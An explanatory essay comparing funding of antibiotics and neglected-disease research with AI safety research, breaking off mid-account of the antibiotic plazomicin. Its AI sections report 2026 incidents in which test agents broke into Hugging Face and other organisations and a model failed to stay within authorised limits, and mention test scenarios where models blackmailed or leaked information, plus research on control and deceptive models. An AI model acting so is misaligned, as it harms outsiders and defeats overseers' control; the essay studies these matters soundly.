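# Antibiotics, neglected diseases and AI safety: paying for research that markets do not reward

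## Research that society needs and no buyer pays for

Sick people need new antibiotics and medicines for diseases of the poor, but a company that develops either can seldom expect sales to repay the cost. Since about 2007, governments and foundations have tried to make up the difference with grants, purchase guarantees, fixed yearly fees and regulatory privileges that companies can sell. Some of these schemes have run long enough to have a track record. Artificial intelligence (AI) safety research, which aims to understand and prevent harm from AI systems, may have a similar problem, because much of it may earn nothing for the company that pays for it.

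### Private and social return

An invention's private return is what the inventor earns from it, and its social return is the total benefit to everyone, including the inventor. Almost every useful invention has a higher social return than private return. *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026) cites work by the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators keep only a fraction of the value they create.

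A company that keeps a tenth of the value of a new drug will still develop it if that tenth covers the cost, including the cost of failed attempts. Society gains from research whenever the expected social return, S, exceeds the expected cost, C, but a company will do the research only when its own expected return, P, exceeds C. Projects with P < C < S therefore go undone unless somebody other than the customer pays.

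A course of COVID-19 vaccine was worth an estimated $5,800 to the world, while buyers paid $6 to $40, according to *AI Philanthropy Should Buy the Breakthroughs Markets Won't*, an August 2026 post from the Center for Global Development, a think tank that works on poverty and aid. The figures come from *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021), which a group of economists wrote when most of the world was still waiting for doses. They assumed enough factory capacity to make 3 billion courses a year, half of it running from January 2021 and the rest from April. They put the harm of each month of the pandemic at $1 trillion, twice the International Monetary Fund's figure for lost output, to allow for damage to health and schooling. On these assumptions, vaccination was worth $17.4 trillion over two years, and dividing by 3 billion gives $5,800.

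The number is the average value, across all 3 billion courses of annual capacity, of being able to make one course every year, not the value of a single course. Each further billion adds less than the one before. For someone deciding whether to build another factory in early 2021, the better figure is the value of the next billion courses of capacity, which Castillo and colleagues put at $576 per course if the factory opened in July and $989 if it opened in April. If such a factory sold two courses for each unit of capacity over the two years, at $40 each, its value to the world would be about seven times its revenue, even on the lower estimate.

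The manufacturers did not necessarily lose money, but they supplied too slowly. A contract for a fixed number of courses at a fixed price brings in the same revenue whether the company delivers in six months or in two years, so the company saves money by building a smaller factory and taking longer to fill the order. Castillo and colleagues therefore wanted governments to pay for capacity instead of courses. Undersupply includes products that arrive late as well as those that never appear.

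### Four causes, and a fifth

The Center for Global Development lists four causes of the gap and adds that most inventions worth funding are affected by more than one.

Much of a product's benefit may go to people who never buy it. Economists call an effect on someone outside the decision an externality. Vaccination, for example, also protects the people whom the vaccinated person would otherwise have infected, but Glennerster, Che and colleagues point out in *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics* that few people will pay extra to protect strangers. Prevention is also at a disadvantage because a company can often earn more from treating someone who has fallen ill than from selling the same person a preventive beforehand.

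Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude people who have not paid, as with a street lamp. Scientific knowledge comes close, because any number of people can use a result at once, and secrecy or patents exclude only some of them. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that private firms underinvest in research for this reason. Public goods invite free riding, which means enjoying the shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it, and governments do this as readily as firms. Glennerster and colleagues describe general vaccine technology as a global public good on which countries can free ride. But they argue that the United States alone would gain enough from a universal COVID-19 vaccine to justify large spending on it, whatever other countries did. Free riding is most harmful when no single party gains enough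 to pay for the research alone.

Second, markets underfund research whose results are easy to copy. Imitators have no research to pay for, so they can sell at a price that leaves the inventor nothing. Patents are meant to prevent this by forbidding copying for a term of years, but they keep prices high for the public while they last. In some cases a patent gives little protection. A company might run expensive trials to show that an old, unpatented heart drug also works against another disease, but pharmacists could then fill every prescription with the cheapest generic version. The Center for Global Development includes this kind of repurposing on its list of research that donors should reward, at about $1 billion for each pairing of a drug with a disease.

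A strong buyer can discourage research by forcing down the price after a product has been invented. Before the research begins, a health ministry would gladly agree to a price that covers the cost of the research. Once the company has spent the money, it will do better to accept any price above the cost of manufacture than to sell nothing, and a buyer who controls most of the market knows this. Companies can foresee this and decide not to invest, which economists call the hold-up problem. In Statecraft's interview *How to Shape a Market*, Christopher Snyder, a Dartmouth economist who helped to design a large vaccine purchase scheme, said that Gavi, the partnership that buys vaccines for poor countries, may face only about three makers of a newer vaccine, and that those firms worry about how hard it will bargain. A binding price set in advance removes some of that worry.

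A government may be willing to pay more for a product but be politically unable to do so openly. Glennerster and colleagues note that COVID-19 vaccines sold for less than $60 a course in 2022, and they connect this with public distaste for profiting from a pandemic. The pressure to keep prices low is strongest in an emergency, when a higher price would also do the most to speed up supply.

These four causes don't include poverty, although the Center for Global Development does list vaccines for diseases of poor people among the things that markets undersupply. Market demand depends on what people can pay, so a parent with no money for a vaccine adds nothing to demand, however much she wants it. For example, drug companies had little reason to make the pneumococcal vaccine, which protects children against a common cause of pneumonia, in bulk for poor countries because, according to Works in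 Progress' *How to start an advance market commitment* (2024), the governments there could afford only very low prices.

Markets fail to reward research on neglected diseases and on antibiotics for different reasons. Neglected diseases attract little commercial research because they mainly affect poor people, who cannot pay for the drugs they need. A new antibiotic may have patients who can pay, but doctors hold it in reserve to slow the development of resistance, which leaves the company with few sales. In one scenario in *Optimal subscription models to pay for antibiotics*, giving the new drug to some patients has a negative value for society because the extra resistance outweighs the gain. More paying buyers would solve the problem for neglected diseases, but payments that rise with each sale of an antibiotic can make matters worse.

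### Paying for effort and paying for results

Funders have two basic ways to pay for research that the market will not support. Push funding pays for the effort before anyone knows the result, as a grant from the US National Institutes of Health does. A pull incentive is money or a right that the funder promises in advance and gives only for a specified result. Britain's Board of Longitude used pull incentives after 1714, when it gave prizes for ways to work out a ship's longitude to within one degree. Ordinary sales are also a pull incentive, as Snyder points out, since customers pay only for things that exist. Advance market commitments, which are binding promises to buy or subsidise a product that does not yet exist, imitate those sales where the real ones would be too small.

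A funder that relies on push funding alone, paying for research up front, must guess which teams to back. Teams know more than the funder about their own ability and costs, and they have reason to sound confident. Once the funder has paid, it cannot easily tell how hard they are working. Requests for proposals, expert panels and track records help only as far as they reflect real ability, and Clancy and colleagues cite evidence that expert reviewers tend to avoid risk and mark down novel ideas. Push funding still has a large advantage in basic research, where nobody can name the useful result in advance. It also lets researchers publish intermediate findings, which competitors for a prize have reason to hide.

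A pull incentive pays only for success, so the funder doesn't have to guess which teams will succeed. Anyone may try, and those who expect to fail don't take part. But every team has to finance its own work until the end. Clancy and colleagues explain that this is expensive because companies and university laboratories pay more for capital than a government does, and the difference compounds with every year of waiting.

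To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose that an attempt costs $10 million now, takes ten years and succeeds one time in four, and that capital costs the team 11% a year and the government 3%.

| | Prize for success | Grants in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Outlay today | $10 million by each team | $40 million by the government, for four attempts |
| Value of that outlay after ten years | $28 million per team | $54 million in all |
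| What the funder pays per success, in year-ten money | about $114 million, to cover a one-in-four chance | about $54 million |

The prize costs about twice as much as the grants. This comparison favours grants, because the table assumes that grant-funded teams are as good, and work as hard, as teams that put up their own money. If the grants went to teams with one chance in nine of success, they would lose their advantage. But the table also leaves out teams that cannot raise $10 million at any interest rate. These teams cannot compete however large the prize is, and one of them may have the best idea. Clancy and colleagues conclude that, where many teams are short of cash, pull incentives can lower the overall chance of success even though each remaining team tries harder.

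A promise of payment also cannot make up for missing science. In 2007 Congress required American fuel suppliers to blend rising volumes of biofuel into their fuel, which in effect guaranteed a market. Ethanol from maize, a mature technology, met its targets through 2022. Ethanol from the fibrous parts of plants still needed scientific advances, and it fell so far short that the Environmental Protection Agency repeatedly cut the required volumes. Clancy and colleagues use this case to show that the same policy can succeed for one technology and fail for another, depending on how mature each is.

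Funders can also combine grants and rewards by paying for early exploration with grants and offering a reward for the finished product, or by splitting a long project into stages and paying at each one. NASA paid in stages when it wanted private spacecraft to supply the International Space Station, so companies with less capital, including SpaceX, could take part.

Much of this literature comes from one circle. Snyder co-wrote the vaccine estimates, the chapter by Glennerster and colleagues, and the paper by Clancy and colleagues. He is also a faculty director of the Market Shaping Accelerator, a University of Chicago body that designs pull incentives. The Accelerator's director wrote the Center for Global Development post that asks donors to fund $10 billion to $12 billion of these incentives. These researchers' agreement with one another is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Their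 account of where pull incentives fail is easier to trust because it runs against their interest.

### Does AI safety research lack a buyer?

Two separate externalities could leave AI safety underfunded. First, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many of the people whom an AI system could hurt are third parties, and the harm is often diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, so the developer bears only part of the loss and has less reason to prevent it. Second, a company that publishes a better way to test whether a model is safe helps its competitors as much as itself. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the standard argument for public research grants to AI safety: exploratory safety research has large upfront fixed costs and its benefits spill over to others, so there is probably too little of it.

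Liability or regulation can make an AI developer pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to use existing safety methods. The developer may still prefer to wait for somebody else to invent better methods. That problem needs a different remedy, and it is the one that resembles the problem in medicine.

The size of any shortage of AI safety research is uncertain, because companies do gain from some safety work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one provider sells a language model to several firms that build products on it. Competition generally pushes those firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may spend too little, because it does not collect the full value of its safety investment. This result is theoretical and does not measure real companies' behaviour, but it suggests that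 any shortage is limited to particular parts of the industry. Safety research would need another source of money where its benefits go mostly to people other than the company that pays for it.

Medicine has tried both push funding and pull incentives on this kind of problem for about two decades, with real budgets and products that people can count. The question for AI safety is which of these payments produced work that companies would not otherwise have done, and whether they relied on conditions that AI safety does not share. AI safety may not meet one condition for pull incentives, which is that the funder can describe the result beforehand and check it afterwards. Clancy and colleagues use the safety of AI systems as their example of a problem that a government can state without knowing what a verified solution would look like.

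## Which AI safety work companies pay for and which they do not

Unrewarded safety work is AI safety research that earns the company paying for it little or nothing, because most of the benefits go to others. Charities fund some of this work, and some researchers inside companies do it because they think it matters, but a company interested only in profit would have little or no reason to fund it.

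*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists three ways in which a company can profit from safety research. The research may make a product more useful, improve the company's reputation with customers and recruits, or help it satisfy regulators. Training a chatbot to follow instructions does all three. Research into harm to outsiders, or harm that might come years from now, does much less. Besides using up budget, some safety research hurts a company's business because it delays a release or produces evidence that a product is dangerous.

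### How a safety method became a product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began as safety research and is now a standard step in making a chatbot. A newly trained language model has learned only to predict the next piece of text, so it may respond to a question with a list of similar questions. In RLHF, people compare the model's answers and choose the better ones. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model rates highly.

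Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, published the method of training on human feedback in 2017 as a way to teach a system goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Human feedback did more to please users than a hundredfold increase in size. It also made chatbots less likely to embarrass the companies that made them by saying something offensive.

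RLHF works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones, which will get harder as AI systems take on work that people don't fully understand. This weakness matters more for safety than for sales. Researchers have proposed ways round it, such as debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments in front of a human judge. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to spend on the forms of human feedback that already worked and to neglect debate, because its benefits were further off and less certain. Companies can therefore pay for some parts of a research programme and not others.

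### What the companies publish

Delaney and colleagues searched a preprint server and the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for papers on safe AI development that the companies published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 and put each into the category that fitted it best. Of these, 31 were about human feedback, 19 about interpretability (translating a model's internal numbers into concepts that people understand), 10 about robustness (reliable behaviour on strange or hostile inputs) and 9 about tests for dangerous abilities. These four topics made up 86% of the total.

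They then asked whether companies had a reason to do more on the remaining topics, and picked out three that would probably progress slowly without outside money. One is multi-agent safety, which covers harm caused by AI systems interacting, such as pricing programs colluding. They found no papers on it, and companies have little reason to work on it because outsiders would struggle to decide whose system was at fault. Another is safety by design, which aims to replace today's training methods with ones that allow stronger safety guarantees. This could take many years, and the first results would probably be less capable than existing systems.

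The third topic is model organisms of misalignment. These are small AI systems that researchers build to misbehave on purpose, so that they can study the misbehaviour as biologists study disease in mice. Publishing such work may alarm the public, give regulators a reason to act, and make it harder for a company to plead ignorance in court after an accident. Yet Anthropic's researchers pioneered the approach, and Anthropic also wrote most of the interpretability papers. Delaney and colleagues suspect that the company's own values and history explain some of this, so a published paper does not prove that the market pays for its topic.

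The count has other weaknesses. It probably understates commercially useful work, because companies may keep robustness research secret from attackers and hide profitable results from rivals. The search also missed some relevant DeepMind work on cooperation between AI systems because the titles lacked the right keywords. When *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* appeared on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, a reader asked why its neglected topics did not include control, which means limiting the damage that an AI system can do even if it is trying to misbehave. Control had no papers and little commercial appeal. The reason given was that companies would take it up if outside researchers showed that it was promising, but those researchers would need funding first.

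The 2026 post *How much of ML research is about AI safety* gives a larger count than the 2024 one. A language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine learning conferences and classed 2,328 as safety papers. Their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The table compares the two counts, but their topics match only roughly, so small differences are not meaningful.

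| Topic | Three companies, January 2022 to July 2024 (80 papers) | Three conferences, 2019 to 2026 (2,328 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback and oversight | 39% | 27% |
| Interpretability | 24% | 28% |
| Robustness, including deliberate attacks on models | 13% | 25% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 11% | 2% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0% | 2% |
| Control | 0% | 0.4% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1% | 0.2% |

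Most of the conference papers have no known link to an AI company, yet most of the topics that companies neglect are also rare in these papers. Lack of profit therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Control and model organisms are young topics, and a count of conference papers misses much of the work on them, which appears in preprints, reports and blog posts.

The influence of profit is clearer in research on harm from products already in use. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities. They searched titles and abstracts for eight areas of risk, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These areas came up in 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. The universities published 53 papers on misinformation and the companies 8. The companies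 came close only on accuracy, with 24 papers to the universities' 28, although the universities published more than twice as many papers overall. Accuracy covers false statements and coding errors, which paying customers notice.

None of the papers on how AI systems influence behaviour covered addiction or users who form relationships with chatbots. *Brainrot* (2026) also treats addiction as an overlooked risk, along with deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop using. People might use a chatbot less if it were less habit-forming, so successful research could reduce the company's revenue.

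The universities' 6% is also low, even though they have no product to protect. Strauss and colleagues attribute part of the gap to data. Companies hold the records of how people use their systems and seldom share them, because the records might contain evidence of bias, privacy leaks or manipulation that could be used in a lawsuit. Paying academics to study these harms would achieve little without access to the records.

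### Catastrophic risks are partly covered

Companies pay for some work to prevent catastrophes as well as everyday failures. At least 12 had published or announced frontier safety frameworks by November 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). These frameworks are policies for testing and controlling a company's most capable models, and they focus on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that act on their own. A company has a selfish reason to test whether its model could help somebody build a weapon, because it would suffer badly if that happened.

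But many of the measures are voluntary, and companies differ widely in what they do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades for safety. All three were still competing with the companies that scored better.

Most of the frameworks also omit discrimination. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, name Nvidia and Cohere as the exceptions among those they discuss. They also used a language model to classify 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. The gap is partly a result of the sorting, because each paper went into a single class, and ethics was defined to cover discrimination and privacy, while safety covered misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Their reading of the frameworks doesn't depend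 on this sorting, so it is better evidence that companies have made few commitments about harm to particular groups.

### When a safety score measures general ability

Counting papers by topic means trusting the label "safety". In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked that label by testing whether models do better on safety tests simply because they are more capable. If they do, a company can raise its safety score by building the more capable product it would have built anyway.

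Their main analysis used 26 chat models. They collected each model's results on ordinary ability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to reduce these results to one capability score per model, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. They counted anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

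| Safety test (a higher score is always safer) | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Judging everyday moral questions (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Giving helpful answers in conversation (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 33% |
| Resisting human-written prompts that try to defeat safeguards | −31% |
| Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −67% |
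| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −88% |

Around half of the safety tests closely tracked general capability. Ren and colleagues collected many intuitive arguments that they said nobody should trust without measurement. One was that "alignment" in practice means business alignment, because the human preferences that models learn are mostly about tasks such as writing code and summarising documents. Their results for the two human preference tests they measured were consistent with this argument.

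Where the correlation is strongly negative, ordinary progress makes the problem worse and somebody has to work on it separately. Companies may still be rewarded for that work. For example, they have good reason to stop users from defeating their safeguards, because the results end up in the news. Safety work is unrewarded only if better products would not deliver it anyway and the company would not gain enough by paying for it separately. Ren and colleagues measured only the first condition.

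Their method describes test results across many models, which may not apply to a particular research project. For example, a common measure of whether a model is as confident as it should be has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across models, but it can still show whether a new technique improves a single model. A low correlation also doesn't make a test good. Their broader conclusion, that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide for research, goes well beyond what correlations can support.

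Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined the question for AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools, in *Safety, or Just Capability?* They ran four agent-safety tests on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of these tests, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions show unsafe behaviour. Models with more general knowledge tended to get higher headline scores (a rank correlation of 0.76 on one knowledge test), but they were hardly better at recognising harmless records as safe (0.16). A program that answered "unsafe" every time would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

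The models' safety rankings also differed between tests. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, came first of 18 on refusing to complete harmful tasks and last on recognising harmless records. The harmful-task test measures how much of the task a model completes, so a weak model may look safe because it cannot finish the task. Each model took each test only once, and Wang and colleagues call all their analyses exploratory. Still, their results agree with the 2024 finding that a safety score can rise or fall with general ability depending on the measure. In made-up scenarios where models could blackmail somebody or leak information, the models with more knowledge tended to behave worse.

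### Does paid work crowd out the rest?

Paid alignment work might crowd out other safety work and worsen its shortage. Companies can hire people who would otherwise have studied unrewarded problems, and funders and students may conclude from the success of RLHF that safety is already being handled. The counterargument is that paid work brings people into the field, trains them and produces tools that researchers can later use on unrewarded problems.

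The paper counts show little sign that researchers were crowded out. The three conferences accepted 9 safety papers in 2019 and 999 in 2026, although one had not yet met at the time of the 2026 count, so the pool of researchers was clearly not fixed. Most of the growth came from newcomers. In 2019, 5 of the 9 papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 papers whose text was available in 2026. Research on monitoring AI systems and on models that deceive their developers grew from almost nothing as chatbots became a large business.

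Some direct evidence also supports the reply. Google DeepMind led 42 of the safety papers but had an author on 107, and *How much of ML research is about AI safety* links such gaps to company researchers who co-write and mentor work led by others. Tools have also carried over. In one control method, a weaker, trusted model checks code written by a stronger, untrusted one. Delaney and colleagues note that this method is technically similar to earlier ones in which AI models help people evaluate other models.

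It is more plausible that company research draws attention away from other topics. Strauss and colleagues found that the five companies' generative AI papers had about 120,000 citations and the universities' about 79,000, although the universities had published more than twice as many papers. The companies' most influential safety papers were on alignment and testing, so other researchers read most about these topics. Ren and colleagues add that researchers may describe work on general capability as safety research to win grants, in which case money meant for work that markets do not reward pays for research that companies would fund anyway. They don't estimate how often this happens.

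Neither side has evidence of what the people doing paid work would have done otherwise, which would settle the matter. Company publications can't supply it. Finke's *How much of AI labs' research is safety* used a language model to classify 378 publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind from their titles, and Anthropic's safety share appeared to be falling. Commenters replied that the count left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, and that companies publish so little of their work on improving their main models that outsiders cannot calculate the share at all. One commenter took the crowding-out argument much further and claimed, without offering evidence, that the world would be slightly safer if the companies had no safety teams, because campaigners would find it easier to get the companies shut down.

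### What the 2026 incidents changed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. After another incident in September, it paused training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. The company wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

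These events are the best argument that the market now pays for safety. A company that cannot sell a finished model until its agents stay within their limits has a reason to fund research on keeping them there. In 2024 Delaney and colleagues saw little commercial use for control, except that it might let companies deploy systems they did not fully trust. That use now directly affects whether OpenAI can release its next model.

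But pausing a release does not by itself fund research, and a company can protect its own release without sharing what it learns. Each company needs a method that soon works on its own models. Publishing a general method would also help its rivals, so the market may not reward publication even when using the method is profitable.

It was also clear who was responsible for the incidents, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to one company, which had to answer for them. If agents from several companies did harm together, each company could blame the others, so the case for outside funding of multi-agent safety is about as strong as it was in 2024. Slow harms, such as dependence on chatbots or biased decisions about people who never chose to use AI, rarely produce an event that stops a release.

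The incidents also give companies little more reason to look for dangers that have not yet appeared. A company can wait for a failure and then pay to fix it. Building model organisms would reveal the danger earlier, but at some legal and political risk to whoever built them. The incidents do not remove the difficulty with safety by design, which would pay off only if companies gave up methods that currently earn them billions.

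Companies have mixed incentives to pay for independent testing. They want tests that reassure customers and regulators, but they also gain if the tests are easy to pass. Outside testers who depend on companies for their fees are similarly tempted to be lenient, as financial auditors are. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend that governments and philanthropists support work on safety tests however much companies spend on it.

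## Why selling an antibiotic does not repay its development

Drug companies use a standard calculation to decide which projects to fund, comparing what a drug will cost with what it will earn. This makes the case against investing in antibiotics easier to put into figures than the case against investing in AI safety.

### How a company values a drug that does not exist yet

Money that arrives in ten years is worth less than money today, and most drug projects fail before they earn anything. Risk-adjusted net present value (rNPV) allows for both. It takes the profit or loss in each year of a project, multiplies it by the chance that the project lasts that long, reduces it to reflect the wait, and adds up the results:

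rNPV = Σ q(t) × [R(t) − C(t)] ÷ (1 + r)^t

R(t) and C(t) are the revenue and cost in year t, and q(t) is the chance that the project reaches that year. The discount rate, r, is the yearly return that investors could earn elsewhere at similar risk. For example, a one-in-four chance of a $100 million profit in ten years is worth $8.8 million today if r is 11%. *Economics of Public Antibiotics Development* (Okhravi, 2020) uses a version of this formula and assumes that a company starts a project if the total is zero or more.

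### An illustrative antibiotic

This example uses a hypothetical drug. Its costs and odds come from a World Health Organization model, one of several listed in *Sizing A Market Entry Reward for the Development of New Antibiotics* (Evans, Meyer and Conti, 2024). Phase 1 trials mainly test whether a drug is safe, Phase 2 trials look for early evidence that it works, and Phase 3 trials test it on hundreds or thousands of patients. The last column shows each cost multiplied by the chance of reaching that stage and discounted at 11% a year.

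| Stage | Years | Cost ($ million) | Chance of success | Chance of reaching this stage | Expected cost today ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | 3.8 | 14.7 | 36.7% | 100% | 12.1 |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 | 10.1 | 61.0% | 36.7% | 2.3 |
| Phase 2 | 1.9 | 26.3 | 45.6% | 22.4% | 3.1 |
| Phase 3 | 2.0 | 96.3 | 69.1% | 10.2% | 4.2 |
| Regulator's review | 1.1 | 15.5 | 87.5% | 7.1% | 0.4 |

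The expected cost of a project is low, about $22 million, because most projects end before the expensive trials. But only about 6 in 100 reach the market, after ten years, and revenue from those few has to cover the cost of all the rest. For a developer to break even, a successful drug must be worth about $1.04 billion on the day it goes on sale.

Suppose doctors eventually give the drug to 20,000 patients a year, for ten days each, at $250 a day. Sales then peak at $50 million a year, the figure Evans and colleagues also assume. Sales take five years to reach that level. The patent expires ten years after launch, and generic copies then halve the revenue for another ten years. Making and distributing the drug costs 30% of revenue, and the company spends a further $95 million in the first three years on the launch and follow-up studies.

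On these assumptions the drug is worth $113 million at launch, about a ninth of what it needs to be worth. At the outset the project is worth minus $19.6 million, so a company that cares only about profit will not start it.

A company that has developed the drug will still launch it, because the development money is already spent and selling the drug would gain it $113 million. But antibiotics launched between 2010 and 2020 had a median revenue of $16 million a year, according to Evans and colleagues. If the imaginary drug's sales peaked at that level, the company would lose about $19 million by selling it, even if somebody else had paid for all the research.

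### Changing one thing at a time

Four things hold down an antibiotic's sales. Stewardship, the practice of restricting use to slow resistance, limits the number of patients. Cheap generic antibiotics limit the price. Treatment lasts days rather than years. Hospitals often receive a fixed payment for each patient's stay, whatever drugs they use.

Fixed payments to hospitals affect both the price and the use of a new antibiotic. A hospital that gives a patient a $2,500 course of the new drug instead of a $100 generic has to cover the extra $2,400 itself.

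The table removes one obstacle at a time from the imaginary drug. The sizes of the changes are invented.

| Single change | Peak yearly sales | Value of the project at the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | −$19.6 million |
| Generic copies never arrive | $50 million | −$18.8 million |
| No cheap rivals, so the price doubles | $100 million | −$15.5 million |
| Hospitals get separate payment, so price and use both double | $200 million | −$7.3 million |
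| Doctors stop reserving the drug and use it five times as often | $250 million | −$3.2 million |
| Patients take the drug all year | $1,825 million | +$126 million |

Patent expiry reduces returns only slightly, because it comes some 20 years after the project starts and sales are small anyway. To break even, the drug needs peak sales of about $288 million, nearly six times the base case. Only longer treatment would raise sales that much, and nobody can lengthen it because a good antibiotic cures the patient quickly.

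The ranking depends on the invented numbers, so it needs checking against real sales. *Antimicrobial Drugs Market Returns Analysis* (Sertkaya, Franz and colleagues, 2022), a study for the US health department, compared 12 antibiotics with 14 cancer drugs and 6 other drugs, chosen because, like antibiotics, they were mostly for short hospital treatments under fixed payments. The study ranked the drugs in each group by how much they improved on existing treatment. Total worldwide sales over the first nine quarters averaged $42 million for the highest-ranking antibiotics, $62 million for the highest-ranking similar drugs, and $1,041 million for the highest-ranking cancer drugs.

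The six similar drugs faced no pressure to slow resistance, yet the best of them sold only about 50% more than the best antibiotics. This suggests that short treatment and fixed payments would keep sales low even without stewardship. The evidence is thin because the study names only two of the six as high-ranking. Evans and colleagues think stewardship may be the most important cause, but they base this on what good medical practice requires and do not measure its effect separately.

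### The drug that doctors save for later

Stewardship restricts the best drugs most. If a new antibiotic kills bacteria that resist all the others, doctors should save it for patients with those infections, so it might sell almost nothing in a year when few people have them. A hospital benefits from having the drug on the shelf but pays only for the doses it uses. Subscription payments, which are fixed yearly fees for access, are meant to change this.

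Doctors told Sertkaya's team that they are cautious about prescribing new antibiotics when older ones are available. A hospital committee has to approve a new drug before anyone can prescribe it, and some hospitals have built their restrictions into their electronic records. When this stewardship works, fewer patients catch resistant infections, which also reduces the market for the next drug.

Companies also find it hard to prove that a new antibiotic is better than existing ones. All 12 antibiotics in the study went through non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new drug is about as good as an existing one. Superiority trials usually need more patients, and patients with a particular resistant infection are hard to recruit, partly because some become too ill to consent before the laboratory has identified the bacteria. A new drug can therefore work when others fail, even though its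 trials show only that it is about as good as a cheaper one.

Hospital laboratories also slow sales. Many use automated machines to test which antibiotics will work against a patient's infection, and a new drug has to be added to those machines. The machines' manufacturers plan these additions in cycles of three to four years, so a drug that misses one cycle may wait years for the next.

Sertkaya and colleagues found that antibiotics with more added benefit tended to sell more than others. But $42 million over nine quarters is less than $19 million a year, so the reward for being better was far too small to pay for the research.

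### What other estimates found

*Analytical Framework for Examining the Value of Antibacterial Products*, a 2014 study from the US health department's planning office (ASPE), estimated the value of starting work on antibiotics for six kinds of infection. The averages ranged from minus $4.5 million for pneumonia caught in hospital to $37.4 million for pneumonia caught elsewhere. The estimates were very uncertain, and Pink Sheet (2014) gave a 90% range of minus $23.5 million to $126.7 million for the hospital pneumonia drug. A co-author of the study wrote in The Incidental Economist's *The broken antibacterial market* that no average came close to $100 million, a common benchmark for a project worth funding.

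These estimates are probably too high. When Okhravi ran a simulation with the study's inputs, between 60% and 89% of projects were worth starting without any help, depending on the infection. Those inputs included peak sales of roughly $220 million to $480 million a year even in the smallest of the six markets, whereas antibiotics launched between 2010 and 2020 averaged $46 million.

A lower estimate, from the London School of Economics, put the value of a new injectable antibiotic at minus $50 million at the time of discovery, according to *The future of antibiotics*. A later review, *From discovery to preparedness*, gives a range of minus $50 million to plus $100 million, compared with $700 million to more than $1 billion for a typical cancer drug. According to the review, these figures come from different years and rest on different assumptions, so they are more reliable for showing which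 drug is worth more than for measuring the difference.

Evans and colleagues calculated that a company would need to be paid $260 million a year for ten years to earn an 11% return, which is close to the imaginary drug's $288 million. Few antibiotics sell that much. In 2022 the best-selling one in the United States, Zosyn, brought in $257 million there, and six of the top ten were generics.

High development costs cannot explain the poor returns on antibiotics. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that, including failures and the cost of capital, it costs $1.5 billion to develop an antibiotic, $3.2 billion for a similar hospital drug and $6.3 billion for a cancer drug. Governments also pay part of the cost of developing antibiotics. Five antibiotics approved between 2014 and 2018 had received nearly half a billion dollars from the US government. Most estimates of returns leave this funding out.

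### Two companies that won approval

Achaogen, a Californian company, raised more than $500 million to develop the antibiotic plazomicin, according to BioCentury's *Cipla’s withdrawal of antibiotic marketing application latest sign of AMR market failure* (2020). Its funders included private investors and the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, a US agency that funds medicines for emergencies. In June 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved plazomicin, under the brand name Zemdri, for complicated urinary tract infections.

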